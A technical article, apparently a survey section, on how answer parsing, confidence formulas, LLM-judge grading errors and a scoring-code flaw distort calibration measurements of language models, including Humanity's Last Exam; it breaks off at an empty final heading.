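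*ABCD* (2026) tries several patterns to find the answer in each MMLU-Pro output and picks an option at random when a model gives no answer. The main pattern matched over 95% of outputs for most models, but only 70% to 80% for two DeepSeek models. A random pick from ten options is right a tenth of the time, whatever confidence accompanied the output, so evaluators who use this rule when measuring calibration would need to keep the random picks separate.

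### Two formulas for the probability of a letter

For lettered options, Karmakar and Chatterjee show that evaluators use two formulas for token confidence under the same name. The raw form takes the probability of the chosen letter $\ell^*$ as the model's first token. The normalized form divides it by the total probability of all valid letters $\mathcal L$:

$$\hat p_{\text{raw}}=P(\ell^*),\qquad \hat p_{\text{norm}}=\frac{P(\ell^*)}{\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal L}P(\ell)}.$$

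Suppose Canberra is option B, and the model's first token is "B" with probability 0.36, another valid letter with probability 0.04, and "The" or some other word with probability 0.60. The raw confidence in Canberra is 0.36, and the normalized confidence is $0.36/0.40=0.90$. If the model is right on 90% of questions with these probabilities, its ECE on them is 0.54 using raw confidence and zero using normalized confidence.

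Across the 125 cells, switching formulas changed the ECE by 0.149 on average. The change was over 0.05 in more than half the cells and over 0.20 in about a quarter. The largest change, 0.825, was for Mistral on film reviews with the prompt variant that altered the output format, where the ECE was 0.891 raw and 0.066 normalized. Mistral must have labelled at least about nine in ten of those reviews correctly while giving the label a raw probability of about 0.1 or less, because nearly all its first-token probability went to tokens that weren't labels.

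Part of the average change in ECE comes from the scoring fault. The study read the chosen letter with one rule and marked the answer with the other, so it could pair the confidence in "C" with a mark for an output whose "C" the marking rule failed to detect. When both steps use the same definition of the prediction, the average change is 0.114 and the median is only 0.017. The choice of formula then hardly matters for most cells, but it changes the ECE substantially for about one in five.

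The gap between raw and normalized confidence depends on the prompt, because the raw value equals the normalized value multiplied by the total probability of the letters. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) measured that total for four prompts in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, a second account of their benchmark. With formal instructions, it averaged 0.99 for instruction-tuned models and 0.24 for base models. With a plainer prompt ending in "The correct answer is", it averaged 0.36 for instruction-tuned models and 0.59 for base models. The average raw confidence of the instruction-tuned models therefore cannot exceed 0.36 with the plainer prompt, even if their normalized confidence is always 1. Comparing base and instruction-tuned models by raw confidence could give opposite results with the two prompts.

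Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend the normalized form, which is the better choice for comparing models on a fixed set of options. However, when the chosen letter is the most probable one, its normalized confidence cannot fall below $1/K$ with $K$ options, or 0.5 with two. Normalizing also discards any sign that the model was likely to output something other than an option letter. With one of the four prompts that Müller and colleagues tested, reasoning models gave the letters a total probability of only 0.002. A normalized confidence of 0.90 then describes only how the model divides that 0.2% among the letters. Publishing the total letter probability next to the ECE would let readers see this.

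Both formulas remain in use. *I-CALM* (2026) takes the raw probability of the chosen letter for GPT-4o mini on MMLU-Pro, while *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* normalizes over the letters. Neither formula measures confidence in a reasoned answer if the evaluator reads the first token before the reasoning starts, as Karmakar and Chatterjee did for the step-by-step prompt. That confidence applies to the answer the model would give immediately, but the evaluator grades the answer it gives after reasoning.

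### Replies without a readable confidence

For verbalized confidence, the evaluator sent a follow-up message asking for a decimal between 0 and 1, and the model had eight tokens in which to reply. Karmakar and Chatterjee left a cell out of the verbalized averages if fewer than 80% of its replies contained a readable value. Most of the failures came from one model with one prompt. These are Mistral's parse rates:

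| Benchmark | Plain request | Instruction rearranged | Three solved examples | No explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.002 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.988 |
| MNLI | 0.046 | 0.346 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| AG News | 0.006 | 0.366 | 0.866 | 0.994 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.206 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 1.000 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.424 | 0.996 | 0.286 | 0.952 |

On the film reviews, one reply in 500 was readable after the plain request. Averaging the four prompts gives a parse rate of 0.72, which makes the problem look moderate and spread across the whole benchmark. The plain request told the model to answer with only the letter, at least for the science and exam questions, and Mistral may have kept following that instruction when the next message asked for a number. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised Mistral's parse rate on ARC-Challenge from 0.206 to 0.776 but left its rate on AG News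 at 0.100.

Dropping unreadable replies can bias the score when they differ from the rest. Suppose 60 of 100 replies are readable, all 60 state 80% confidence, and 48 of them are right. The published ECE is zero. Suppose also that only 12 of the other 40 answers are right, so accuracy over all 100 is 60%. If the model would have stated 80% on those 40 as well, its true ECE is 0.20. If it would have stated 30% on them, its true ECE is zero, as published.

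The parse rate limits how large this bias can be. Let $v$ be the parse rate, $g$ the average overconfidence of the readable replies, and $a_u$ the accuracy of the unreadable ones, whose average confidence $c_u$ is unknown. The average overconfidence over all replies is

$$G=v\,g+(1-v)(c_u-a_u),\qquad 0\le c_u\le1.$$

It is therefore uncertain by up to $1-v$. This is 0.02 at a parse rate of 0.98 but 0.20 at the 0.80 threshold, which is more than the difference in verbalized ECE on MMLU-Pro between the best and worst of the five models. In practice the missing values are unlikely to be so extreme. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 changed average overconfidence on MMLU-Pro by at most 0.02, but this only tests the choice of which cells to include, not the effect of replies missing within them.

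Counting unreadable replies as wrong can also change accuracy comparisons. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* compared a prompt asking for an answer and a stated confidence with a prompt asking for the letter alone. In African languages, the first prompt was less accurate when unreadable replies counted as wrong, but slightly more accurate on the questions where both prompts produced readable replies.

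### Token against verbalized confidence on MMLU-Pro

The exam questions were hard for these models, but the models' confidence did not reflect the difficulty. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated these averages using normalized token confidence, over the two or three prompts per model that passed the parse threshold. The step-by-step prompt was not one of those prompts, so its scoring fault does not explain the errors.

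| Model | Verbalized ECE | Token ECE | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.608 | 0.192 | 0.416 | 0.294 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.625 | 0.085 | 0.540 | 0.227 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.673 | 0.315 | 0.358 | 0.259 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.707 | 0.125 | 0.582 | 0.275 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.783 | 0.497 | 0.286 | 0.157 |

Moving from token to verbalized confidence raised the ECE by between 0.286 and 0.582, while the models differed by at most 0.175 in verbalized ECE. Choosing to measure verbalized confidence therefore affects the ECE more than choosing among these five models. This is because all five stated average confidence between about 83% and 98% but were right less than a third of the time.

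Token ECE leads to a different conclusion. Llama and Gemma differ by 0.412, while switching to verbalized confidence raises ECE by 0.286 for Gemma and 0.358 for Qwen. A typical pair of models differs by only about 0.20, so the source of the confidence usually matters more here. But the choice of model matters more to an evaluator deciding between Llama and Gemma for a system that uses token probabilities.

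The ranking changes too. Mistral has the second-lowest token ECE but the second-highest verbalized ECE, while Phi moves from third to first. Gemma is last on both. Phi's lead over Llama in verbalized ECE is too small to rely on, because Phi's average leaves out the plain request and Llama's includes it. Llama's average overconfidence is slightly lower than Phi's, at 0.600 against 0.608.

Llama's low token ECE is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that gave equal probability to ten letters and guessed at random would have an ECE near zero.

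An appendix to the study lists somewhat different gaps between verbalized and token ECE, from 0.260 to 0.576, with Mistral's at 0.490 instead of 0.582. The direction is the same for every model. It also stays the same when models state their confidence as a percentage instead of a decimal, which moved the gap by less than 0.10 for every model except Llama. Llama's gap fell from 0.576 to 0.437, but only one of its prompts still passed the parse threshold, so the drop partly reflects the change in which prompts were included.

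On the four easier benchmarks, the gap between verbalized and token ECE was mostly near zero or negative, with individual results ranging from about −0.32 to 0.30. A model that is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence on every answer has little calibration error. The large pipeline effect on MMLU-Pro therefore depends as much on the difficulty of the questions as on the use of verbalized confidence.

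### Where the instruction stands

The audit's most striking prompt effect was a change in accuracy of up to 0.47, which came from moving the instruction relative to the text on tasks that classify a single sentence. Karmakar and Chatterjee describe this as more than the change from any swap of models in their study. Calibration error may change by a different amount. If a model's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.43 while its average confidence stays at 0.90, its ECE will be at least 0.47, but if its average confidence drops to 0.50, its ECE could be as low as 0.07.

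Larger models' accuracy was not reliably more stable across prompts. For each of ten instruction-tuned models, the audit measured the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy over the four prompts that kept the output format. The correlation between this range and model size was between −0.244 and 0.474, depending on the benchmark, and was never statistically significant. On the film reviews, the range was 0.084 for Phi-4-mini and 0.500 for Mistral, which has almost twice as many parameters.

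The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 varied by 0.916 across prompts on the same reviews, so it was 0.084 or lower with at least one prompt. A model that misunderstood the task and guessed between the two labels would still get about half right. The more likely explanation is that this model, which was trained to reason before answering, used its 32 tokens on reasoning, so the scoring rule found no label.

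## Who decides whether an answer is right: judges and correctness rules

A grader can misjudge an answer even when the parser has read it correctly. If a model writes "Canberra, New South Wales", a lenient judge may accept it because the city is right, while a strict one may reject it because the state is wrong.

### How grading errors enter the score

Suppose a judge accepts a share $s$ of the right answers and rejects a share $t$ of the wrong ones. If a model's true accuracy is $a$, its measured accuracy is

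$$\tilde a=s\,a+(1-t)(1-a).$$

The first term counts the right answers the judge accepts, and the second counts the wrong answers it accepts. The letter-extraction fault in Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit was roughly the case $t=1$.

A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones ($s=0.90$, $t=0.95$) can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence has a measured accuracy of 81.5%, so it looks overconfident by 8.5 points. A model that is right 20% of the time and always reports 20% confidence has a measured accuracy of 22%, so it looks slightly underconfident. This judge lowers measured accuracy when true accuracy is above one third and raises it below that. The error is larger for strong models, as it was in the audit.

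The judge can also reverse the calibration ranking of two models. If the weaker model's confidence were 25% instead of 20%, its true ECE would be 0.05 and its measured ECE 0.03. It would then look better calibrated than the stronger model, which has a true ECE of zero and a measured ECE of 0.085.

A lenient judge inflates measured accuracy more for weak models than for strong ones. If a judge accepts 99% of correct answers ($s=0.99$) and rejects 85% of wrong ones ($t=0.85$), a model that is right 90% of the time has a measured accuracy of 90.6%, but a model that is right 20% of the time has a measured accuracy of 31.8%. If the weaker model stated 32% confidence, it would appear well calibrated despite being overconfident by 12 points.

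The same formula applies at each level of confidence. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows this for yes-or-no predictions marked by fallible human annotators. Under the judge with $s=0.90$ and $t=0.95$, a perfectly calibrated model seems overconfident when its stated confidence is above one third and underconfident when it is below. If its confidence values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, its measured ECE is about 0.04. Adding more questions does not remove this error, and a majority vote among annotators does not, in general, remove it either.

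Grading errors lower AUROC too. Let $u$ be the share of accepted answers that are really right and $v$ the share of rejected answers that are really wrong. If the errors are unrelated to confidence, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(u+v-1)(\mathrm{AUROC}-0.5).$$

If two models both have a true AUROC of 0.80, the same judge produces a measured AUROC of 0.65 for the model that is right 90% of the time and 0.74 for the one that is right 20% of the time. Nearly half of the answers the judge rejects from the stronger model are right, which makes that model's confidence look less informative than it is.

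### Error rates of real graders

The values of $s$ and $t$ above are invented, but real ones exist. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) collected 998 answers that five older systems had given to short factual questions. They had annotators look up the facts for 400 of the answers, then compared the annotators' labels with the verdicts of eight standard graders and one of their own, FactForm. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to five of the graders. Because some graders give partial scores, $s$ is the average credit for a right answer and $1-t$ the average credit for a wrong one.

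| Grader | $s$ | $t$ | Measured accuracy if true accuracy is 90% | If true accuracy is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.18 | 0.99 | 16% | 4% |
| Containment | 0.72 | 0.94 | 65% | 19% |
| BEM, a trained answer-comparison model | 0.85 | 0.61 | 80% | 49% |
| Language model judge, yes or no | 0.80 | 0.97 | 72% | 18% |
| FactForm | 0.92 | 0.93 | 83% | 24% |

Exact match is unsuitable for answers like these. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time would have a measured ECE of between 0.07 and 0.25, depending on which of the other four methods scored its answers. The best method also depends on the model's accuracy. BEM distorts measured calibration less than the language model judge does at 90% accuracy, but far more at 20%.

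The judge mostly erred by rejecting right answers, in large part because of the reference answers. About 30% of the answers that the dataset marked incorrect were factually right. In an earlier sample, Feng and colleagues found 26 such answers. Judges given only the references scored those 26 answers at 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges also given retrieved facts scored them at 0.65 to 0.78. FactForm accepts an answer that matches a reference and otherwise checks it against a note based on Wikipedia passages, which are retrieved using only the question. FactForm is better on some answers, but the yes-or-no judge was more accurate on those that the dataset marked correct.

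The quality of a judge also depends on the model behind it. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested seven open-weight judges with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each judge compared 250 answers to reasoning questions with a reference, ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 verdicts. A useful summary is Youden's index,

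$$J=s+t-1,$$

which is the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. If $s$ and $t$ are the same for two models, the measured difference in their accuracy is $J$ times the true difference. With one of the prompts, on a set where half the answers were right, $J$ ranged from 0.09 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.91 for Gemma 4 26B. The smaller model accepted 88% of right answers but also 79% of wrong ones. With that judge, a model that is right 90% of the time would measure 87% and one that is right 20% of the time would measure 80%.

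Asking the same judge again helps little. On the balanced set, ten verdicts from one judge on an answer contained only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts, because each judge tended to repeat its mistakes.

### How verdicts change with the judge and its instructions

Four studies of judge design measured verdicts, scores or preferences, but not calibration. Their consequences for calibration are therefore an inference through the formula.

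*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 60 judge designs, which combined ten judge models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. The judges marked 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and were shown the question and reference answer each time. The designs averaged 96.5% accuracy, ranging from 92.7% to 98.3%. Reasoning effort made almost no difference.

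The designs differed much more in the kind of errors they made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer. Switching from the shortest prompt to the most detailed one lowered leniency by 28.9 points, from 81.3% to 52.4%, and switching the judge model changed it by up to 56.1 points.

These figures sound larger than their effect on accuracy. An error rate of 3.5% means 21 errors in 600 answers. At 81.3% leniency, about 17 of them are wrong answers that the judge accepts and 4 are right answers that it rejects, which raises measured accuracy by 2.2 points. At 52.4% leniency, the two kinds nearly cancel. If the error rate stays the same, the change in measured accuracy is

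$$\Delta\tilde a=2e\,\Delta L,$$

where $e$ is the error rate and $L$ the leniency. This gives about 2 points for the prompt and at most about 4 for the judge model. A model that is overconfident at every level would see its ECE change by the same amount. By comparison, the verbalized ECE of the five commercial models that Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested on questions from this exam ranged from 0.46 to 0.81. With capable judges and a reference answer, the choice of judge therefore matters much less on these questions than the choice of model.

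The estimate may be too low, because the study partly relied on the judges to determine which answers were correct. When at least 90% of the designs agreed on how to grade an answer, the study treated their verdict as correct, so an error that nearly all of them shared would not be counted. A person decided only the remaining 47 cases, and on those, two designs that differed only in the judge model disagreed 36.5% of the time. One judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, erred almost entirely by accepting wrong answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that it may favor answers from a model by the same company. If so, $t$ would depend on which company's model the judge is grading, which would bias comparisons between companies.

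Rewording had a larger effect in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, which covered 825 combinations of dataset, task, judge model and wording. Five judge models each received five versions of the same instructions, and human reviewers confirmed that the versions described the same task. The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When judges scored the correctness of answers from 1 to 5, kappa across wordings averaged 0.47, compared with 0.89 when the wording stayed the same and 0.80 for people who received the different versions. For individual judges, kappa across wordings ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for gpt-oss-120B.

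In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, by contrast, varying the level of detail in the prompt changed only 2.5% of verdicts. Their judges were newer and chose between only two verdicts. A five-point scale gives judges more ways to disagree, and an evaluator who needs right-or-wrong marks has to choose a cutoff on it.

The effect of a prompt can also depend on the judge. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) analyzed 1.07 million scores from four open-weight judges across nine prompting strategies and 27 languages. The judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, the strategy 1.2%, and the interaction between them 5.6%. For question answering, the shares were 25.1%, 5.9% and 24.7%. Translating the instructions into the language of the answer raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32.

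Gemma 3 probably accounts for much of this interaction. The answers in the question-answering data were human-written references, which should score near the top. With the plainest prompt, Gemma 3 gave them an average of only 2.29, but with other strategies its scores were similar to the other judges'. An evaluator who tested prompts on a different judge would have missed this fault.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two good answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the choices differed from the majority. Switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority choice in a quarter of the cases tested, but that test covered only ten tasks. Choosing between two good answers is also harder to do consistently than comparing an answer with a reference, so these rates are weak evidence of how consistently models grade answers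 as right or wrong.

### Errors that depend on confidence

The formula can use the same $s$ and $t$ at every confidence level only if the grader's errors are unrelated to confidence. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that they are often related, because the length of an answer can affect both the grader's errors and the confidence.

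Multiplying token probabilities gives longer answers lower confidence, and some correctness rules also penalize length. ROUGE-L, for example, measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, in the same order, and its common F1 version lowers the score for extra words. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1, while "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores about 0.29 and counts as wrong under the usual cutoff of 0.5. If a confidence measure gives the full sentence a low value because of its length, that low value then appears justified, even though the answer is correct.

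A grading error can make a model's confidence look more informative about which answers are right, but less calibrated. Suppose a model gives 50 short answers with a confidence of 0.8 and 50 long answers with a confidence of 0.4, and half of each group is right. Confidence is unrelated to correctness here, so the true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader rejects every long answer but grades the short ones accurately, the measured AUROC rises to 0.83 and the ECE rises from 0.20 to 0.35.

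Santilli and colleagues varied only the correctness rule, testing seven rules across eight confidence measures, four models and four datasets. The ranking of the confidence measures by AUROC changed with the rule. Answer length, which they included as if it were a confidence measure, was competitive under rules based on word overlap or text similarity but came last when language models judged correctness. On 450 answers that people had also marked, the language model judges agreed best with the human marks.

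*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found a similar problem in tests that use confidence to detect false answers. Replacing ROUGE with a language model judge lowered the AUROC of perplexity (a measure based on average token probability) by up to 45.9%.

Language model judges reduce the problem but do not remove it. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) evaluated seven confidence measures under both human and automated marks, using answers from four small models to 300 questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, verbalized confidence was the best measure under human marks, with an AUROC of 0.92. Automated graders that agreed well with people lowered this by 0.11 on average. Graders of medium quality lowered it by 0.22, and verbalized confidence then ranked around fourth. The measure that was worst under human marks lost only 0.07 with the better graders and 0.05 with the medium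 ones.

Random grading errors alone would produce some of this pattern, because they pull a high AUROC further toward 0.5 than a low one. Luck also contributes, since each comparison used 100 answers and the measure that comes first in a small sample tends to do worse when the answers are marked another way. But random errors would not consistently favor any measure. Ilia and Aziz found that graders of similar overall quality could rank the measures quite differently, depending on which answers they misgraded.

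Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used automated grading. Only 14 of those 61 compared the grader's marks with human marks.

### Recalibrating a model on faulty marks

Faulty marks can do lasting harm when used to adjust a model's confidence. Feng and colleagues studied this with 300 questions and two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B. They fitted several adjustments to the models' stated confidence using exact-match marks, then used those marks to choose the option with the lowest Brier score for each model and dataset. They tested the chosen options on new questions, where people marked 141 answers as right or wrong.

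The adjusted confidence had a Brier score 0.239 lower than the original confidence, a large improvement, when answers were graded by exact match. Its score was 0.103 higher than the original's (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166) when humans graded the same answers with the same confidence values.

This happened because exact match rejected 48 of the 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Measured accuracy was 48%, while true accuracy was 82%, so the adjustments lowered the models' confidence too far. For someone who accepts only answers with at least 80% confidence, the adjustment discarded 57 more right answers per 100 and caught only 8 more wrong ones.

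An identity shows which grading errors matter. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be two confidence values for the same answer, $y_i$ the true mark and $\tilde y_i$ the grader's mark. If $D$ is the Brier score of the first set of values minus that of the second, then

$$D_{\text{grader}}-D_{\text{true}}=-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-q_i)(\tilde y_i-y_i).$$

A grading error does not affect the comparison when the two confidence values are equal. When they differ, rejecting a right answer favors the lower value. In one case, the original confidence in a right answer was 1.00 and the adjusted confidence was 0.72. The original value scores better by 0.08 when the answer is correctly marked right, but the adjusted value scores better by 0.48 when exact match marks it wrong.

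The effect was weaker when Feng and colleagues repeated the procedure with 255 new questions. The adjusted confidence was again worse under human marks, but only by 0.017, and the interval included zero. Hanada and Futami saw a similar reversal with an image classifier. Adjusting it to match people's average votes improved its calibration against those votes but worsened it against the reference labels.

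### Correcting the marks with human-labeled answers

An evaluator who knows $s$ and $t$ can solve the grading-error formula for the true accuracy. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening:

$$\hat a=\frac{\tilde a+t-1}{s+t-1}.$$

For the judge with $s=0.90$ and $t=0.95$, the correction turns the measured 81.5% back into $0.765/0.85=90\%$ and the measured 22% back into 20%. To estimate $s$ and $t$, people mark a sample of the answers that the judge has marked. Hanada and Futami apply the correction within each confidence group to get a corrected ECE. This works if the judge's error rates are the same at every confidence level, but length bias makes them differ.

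The correction divides by $J$, so a poor judge makes it unstable. With $J=0.85$, a one-point error in measured accuracy becomes 1.2 points after correction. With Gemma 3 1B as the judge, it would become 11 points.

Using one model's answers to estimate $s$ and $t$ for every model saves money on human marking, but it can change which model appears better calibrated. In the example below, the judge rejects 95% of each model's wrong answers but accepts a larger share of Model A's right answers, perhaps because their wording is closer to the references.

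| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Stated confidence | 80% | 73% |
| True ECE | 0 | 0.03 |
| Right answers that the judge accepts | 98% | 90% |
| Measured accuracy | 79.4% | 64.5% |
| ECE before correction | 0.006 | 0.085 |
| ECE after correction with Model B's rates | 0.075 | 0.03 |

Model A is better calibrated, and the uncorrected scores show that. The shared correction gives Model B the right ECE but overestimates Model A's accuracy, which makes Model B look better calibrated.

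In a comparison of two models' accuracy, however, a shared correction divides the measured difference by $J$. If $J$ is positive, the correction can enlarge the difference but cannot change its sign. If the judge scored the worse model higher, the correction makes that model's lead look even larger.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a case with biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma 3 appeared to be 12.7 points worse, and a shared correction increased this deficit to 33.0 points. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the correction increased the deficit from 11.5 to 21.8 points. All four estimates had the wrong sign, and their 95% intervals excluded zero.

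Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, $J$ was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Estimating the error rates separately for each model avoided a confidently wrong result, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful.

Another method, PPI++, starts with the accuracy people measured on a sample of the model's own answers, then refines it using the judge's marks on the remaining answers. It gives less weight to the marks of a worse judge. In the biology test, PPI++ put Gemma 3 ahead with both judges, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

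Fiedler recommends publishing $s$, $t$ and $J$ for each model, with intervals, before relying on any corrected comparison. Calibration requires even more human-graded answers than accuracy does, because the judge's error rates may also differ between confidence levels. With ten models and ten confidence groups, an evaluator would need human-graded answers for a hundred combinations, so it may be simpler to have people grade a smaller test in full.

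## Humanity's Last Exam and its calibration column

Public rankings that test dozens of models on thousands of questions can rarely use human graders. The ranking for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the best-known one with a calibration figure for each model, automates both grading and scoring. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI built the exam, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). The exam has 2,500 public questions from mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest ask for a short answer.

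The organizers chose questions that models got wrong. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the page with the official ranking, a short-answer question went on to human review only if several leading models failed it, and a multiple-choice question did if the models did no better than chance. About 13,000 of 70,000 submissions passed.

This filter makes models look overconfident. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. If someone keeps only the questions it got wrong, its confidence is still 80%, but its accuracy is zero. The effect should be weaker for later models, which don't make all the same mistakes. Even so, a large calibration error on HLE doesn't imply an equally large one on ordinary expert questions.

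### From the reply to the calibration error

Scale AI used the same pipeline for the exam and for GSM8k. The model, run at temperature 0 where that setting is available, writes an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Then o3-mini extracts the answer and compares it with the reference answer. The exam uses verbalized confidence partly because it takes less computation. Han and colleagues note that sampled confidence would need about 100 times as much.

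Some replies contain no confidence score. In the UK government's version of the benchmark, documented in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the judge is instructed to record 100% confidence for these replies. Most models get most of the benchmark's questions wrong, so a missing score usually counts as nearly the largest possible error.

Scale Labs computes RMS calibration error with the default settings of an existing program by Dan Hendrycks, one of the exam's organizers. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, follow the official code and give its main setting as $\beta=100$. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* contains a version of an earlier function by Hendrycks, in which $\beta$ is the target number of answers per group. With $\beta=100$, the function sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into groups of 100, adding any remainder to the last group.

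That function has a flaw that would matter if the exam's program shares it. The loop that adds up the squared gaps stops one group early, so it leaves out the answers with the highest confidence. The function still divides by the total number of answers, which in effect treats the missing group as perfectly calibrated. The formula in *AugMix*, another paper that Hendrycks co-wrote, includes every group.

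The number of answers left out depends on the remainder when the total is divided by 100. With 2,500 answers there are 25 groups and the last one holds 100 answers, while with 2,499 there are 24 groups and the last one holds 199.

Leaving out the last group can hide the effect of missing confidence scores. Suppose a model gives 2,500 replies, is right 10% of the time, and states 10% confidence in every reply except 125 that have no score. If the judge records 100% for those 125, the RMS error is about 19% when every group counts and less than 5% when the last group is left out.

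Smaller tests could lose a larger share of their answers. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 proof problems in theoretical computer science, uses the released HLE program with groups of 40. If the program also stops early here, it leaves out the 78 proofs in which each model was most confident, about a fifth of the total.

### Random numbers as a baseline

In April 2025, o3 had a much lower calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam than earlier models. To test whether o3's confidence scores were informative, Han and colleagues replaced each model's scores with random numbers between 0 and 100 and left the answers unchanged.

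| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |

o3 did about as well as random numbers, and the other three models did much worse. The model effect is still large, at 49 points between o3 and o1, but it mostly reflects how high the models' confidence was.

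Random numbers do well here because their average is 50%, which is closer to a low accuracy than 93% is. If confidence $c$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and has nothing to do with correctness, accuracy is $a$ at every level of confidence. With every group included and many answers, the RMS error is

$$\sqrt{\int_0^1(c-a)^2\,dc}=\sqrt{\tfrac1{12}+\left(\tfrac12-a\right)^2}.$$

The second term under the root is the squared difference between average confidence and accuracy. The $1/12$ comes from the spread of the random numbers, so the error is at least 29% at any accuracy. For a model that is right 20% of the time, always stating 100% confidence gives an error of 80%, stating random confidences gives about 42%, and always stating 20% gives nearly zero.

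None of those three strategies requires knowing which answers are right, and all have an AUROC of 0.5. o3's confidence scores were spread almost evenly, much like the random numbers. When Han and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence in ten groups, they saw no strong relationship for o3. They judged this by eye and did not publish an AUROC, so a weak relationship is possible.

Some evidence suggests that the confidence scores respond to difficulty. o3's average confidence was 55% on the exam and 84% on the much easier GSM8k school problems, and o4-mini's was 77% and 99%. Within the exam, though, o3's scores did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Han and colleagues' reworded prompt changed o3's calibration on GSM8k, but they tried the prompt only on those problems.

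Scale Labs treats high calibration error combined with low accuracy as strong evidence that models hallucinate, or make up answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects with two extreme cases. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, although every answer may be made up. A model that is always right and always states 0% confidence has an error of 100%, although it never hallucinates. The objection is correct about the metric, but the models that Scale AI tested did not resemble either case. They gave mostly wrong answers with high confidence, which is a problem for users whether or not it is called hallucination.

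### Why the published baselines are too low

The formula gives a random baseline of 41% for o3 and 51% for o1, but Scale AI published 36% and 45%. These differences are too large to be due to chance, because with 2,500 answers a new set of random numbers would typically change the result by less than one point.

Leaving out the answers with the highest confidence would explain them. If only a share $u$ of the answers enters the sum, the random baseline becomes

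$$\sqrt{\int_0^u(c-a)^2\,dc}=\sqrt{\frac{(u-a)^3+a^3}{3}}.$$

The table compares the published baselines with this formula's results when the last group has 100 answers (out of 2,500) and when it has 199 (out of 2,499).

| Model | Every group included | 100 answers left out | 199 answers left out | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.4% | 38.4% | 35.5% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 43.0% | 39.9% | 37.0% | 39% |
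| o1 | 51.0% | 47.7% | 44.5% | 45% |

All three published figures fall between the values for the smallest and largest possible last group. o3-mini answered fewer questions, but its published baseline of 42% is also below the 47% the formula gives when every group is included.

The errors for the models' own confidence scores also suggest that some answers were left out. If every answer counts, RMS error, like ECE, cannot be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. For o1, that difference is 85 points, but its published error is 83%. The published error is 80% for o3-mini, against a minimum of about 83%, and 57% for o4-mini, against a minimum of about 59%. Rounding cannot explain these shortfalls. If o1 had a gap of 85 points in every group, leaving out 100 of 2,500 answers would lower its error to 83%.

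Judging from the published figures and the related function, the exam's program very probably leaves out the last group. Counting every group would raise most models' calibration errors by a few points but change the ranking little, and o3 would remain far ahead of o1. The flaw matters more when someone compares a model with a random baseline from the formula, or applies the program to a few hundred answers.

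### The ranking in late 2026

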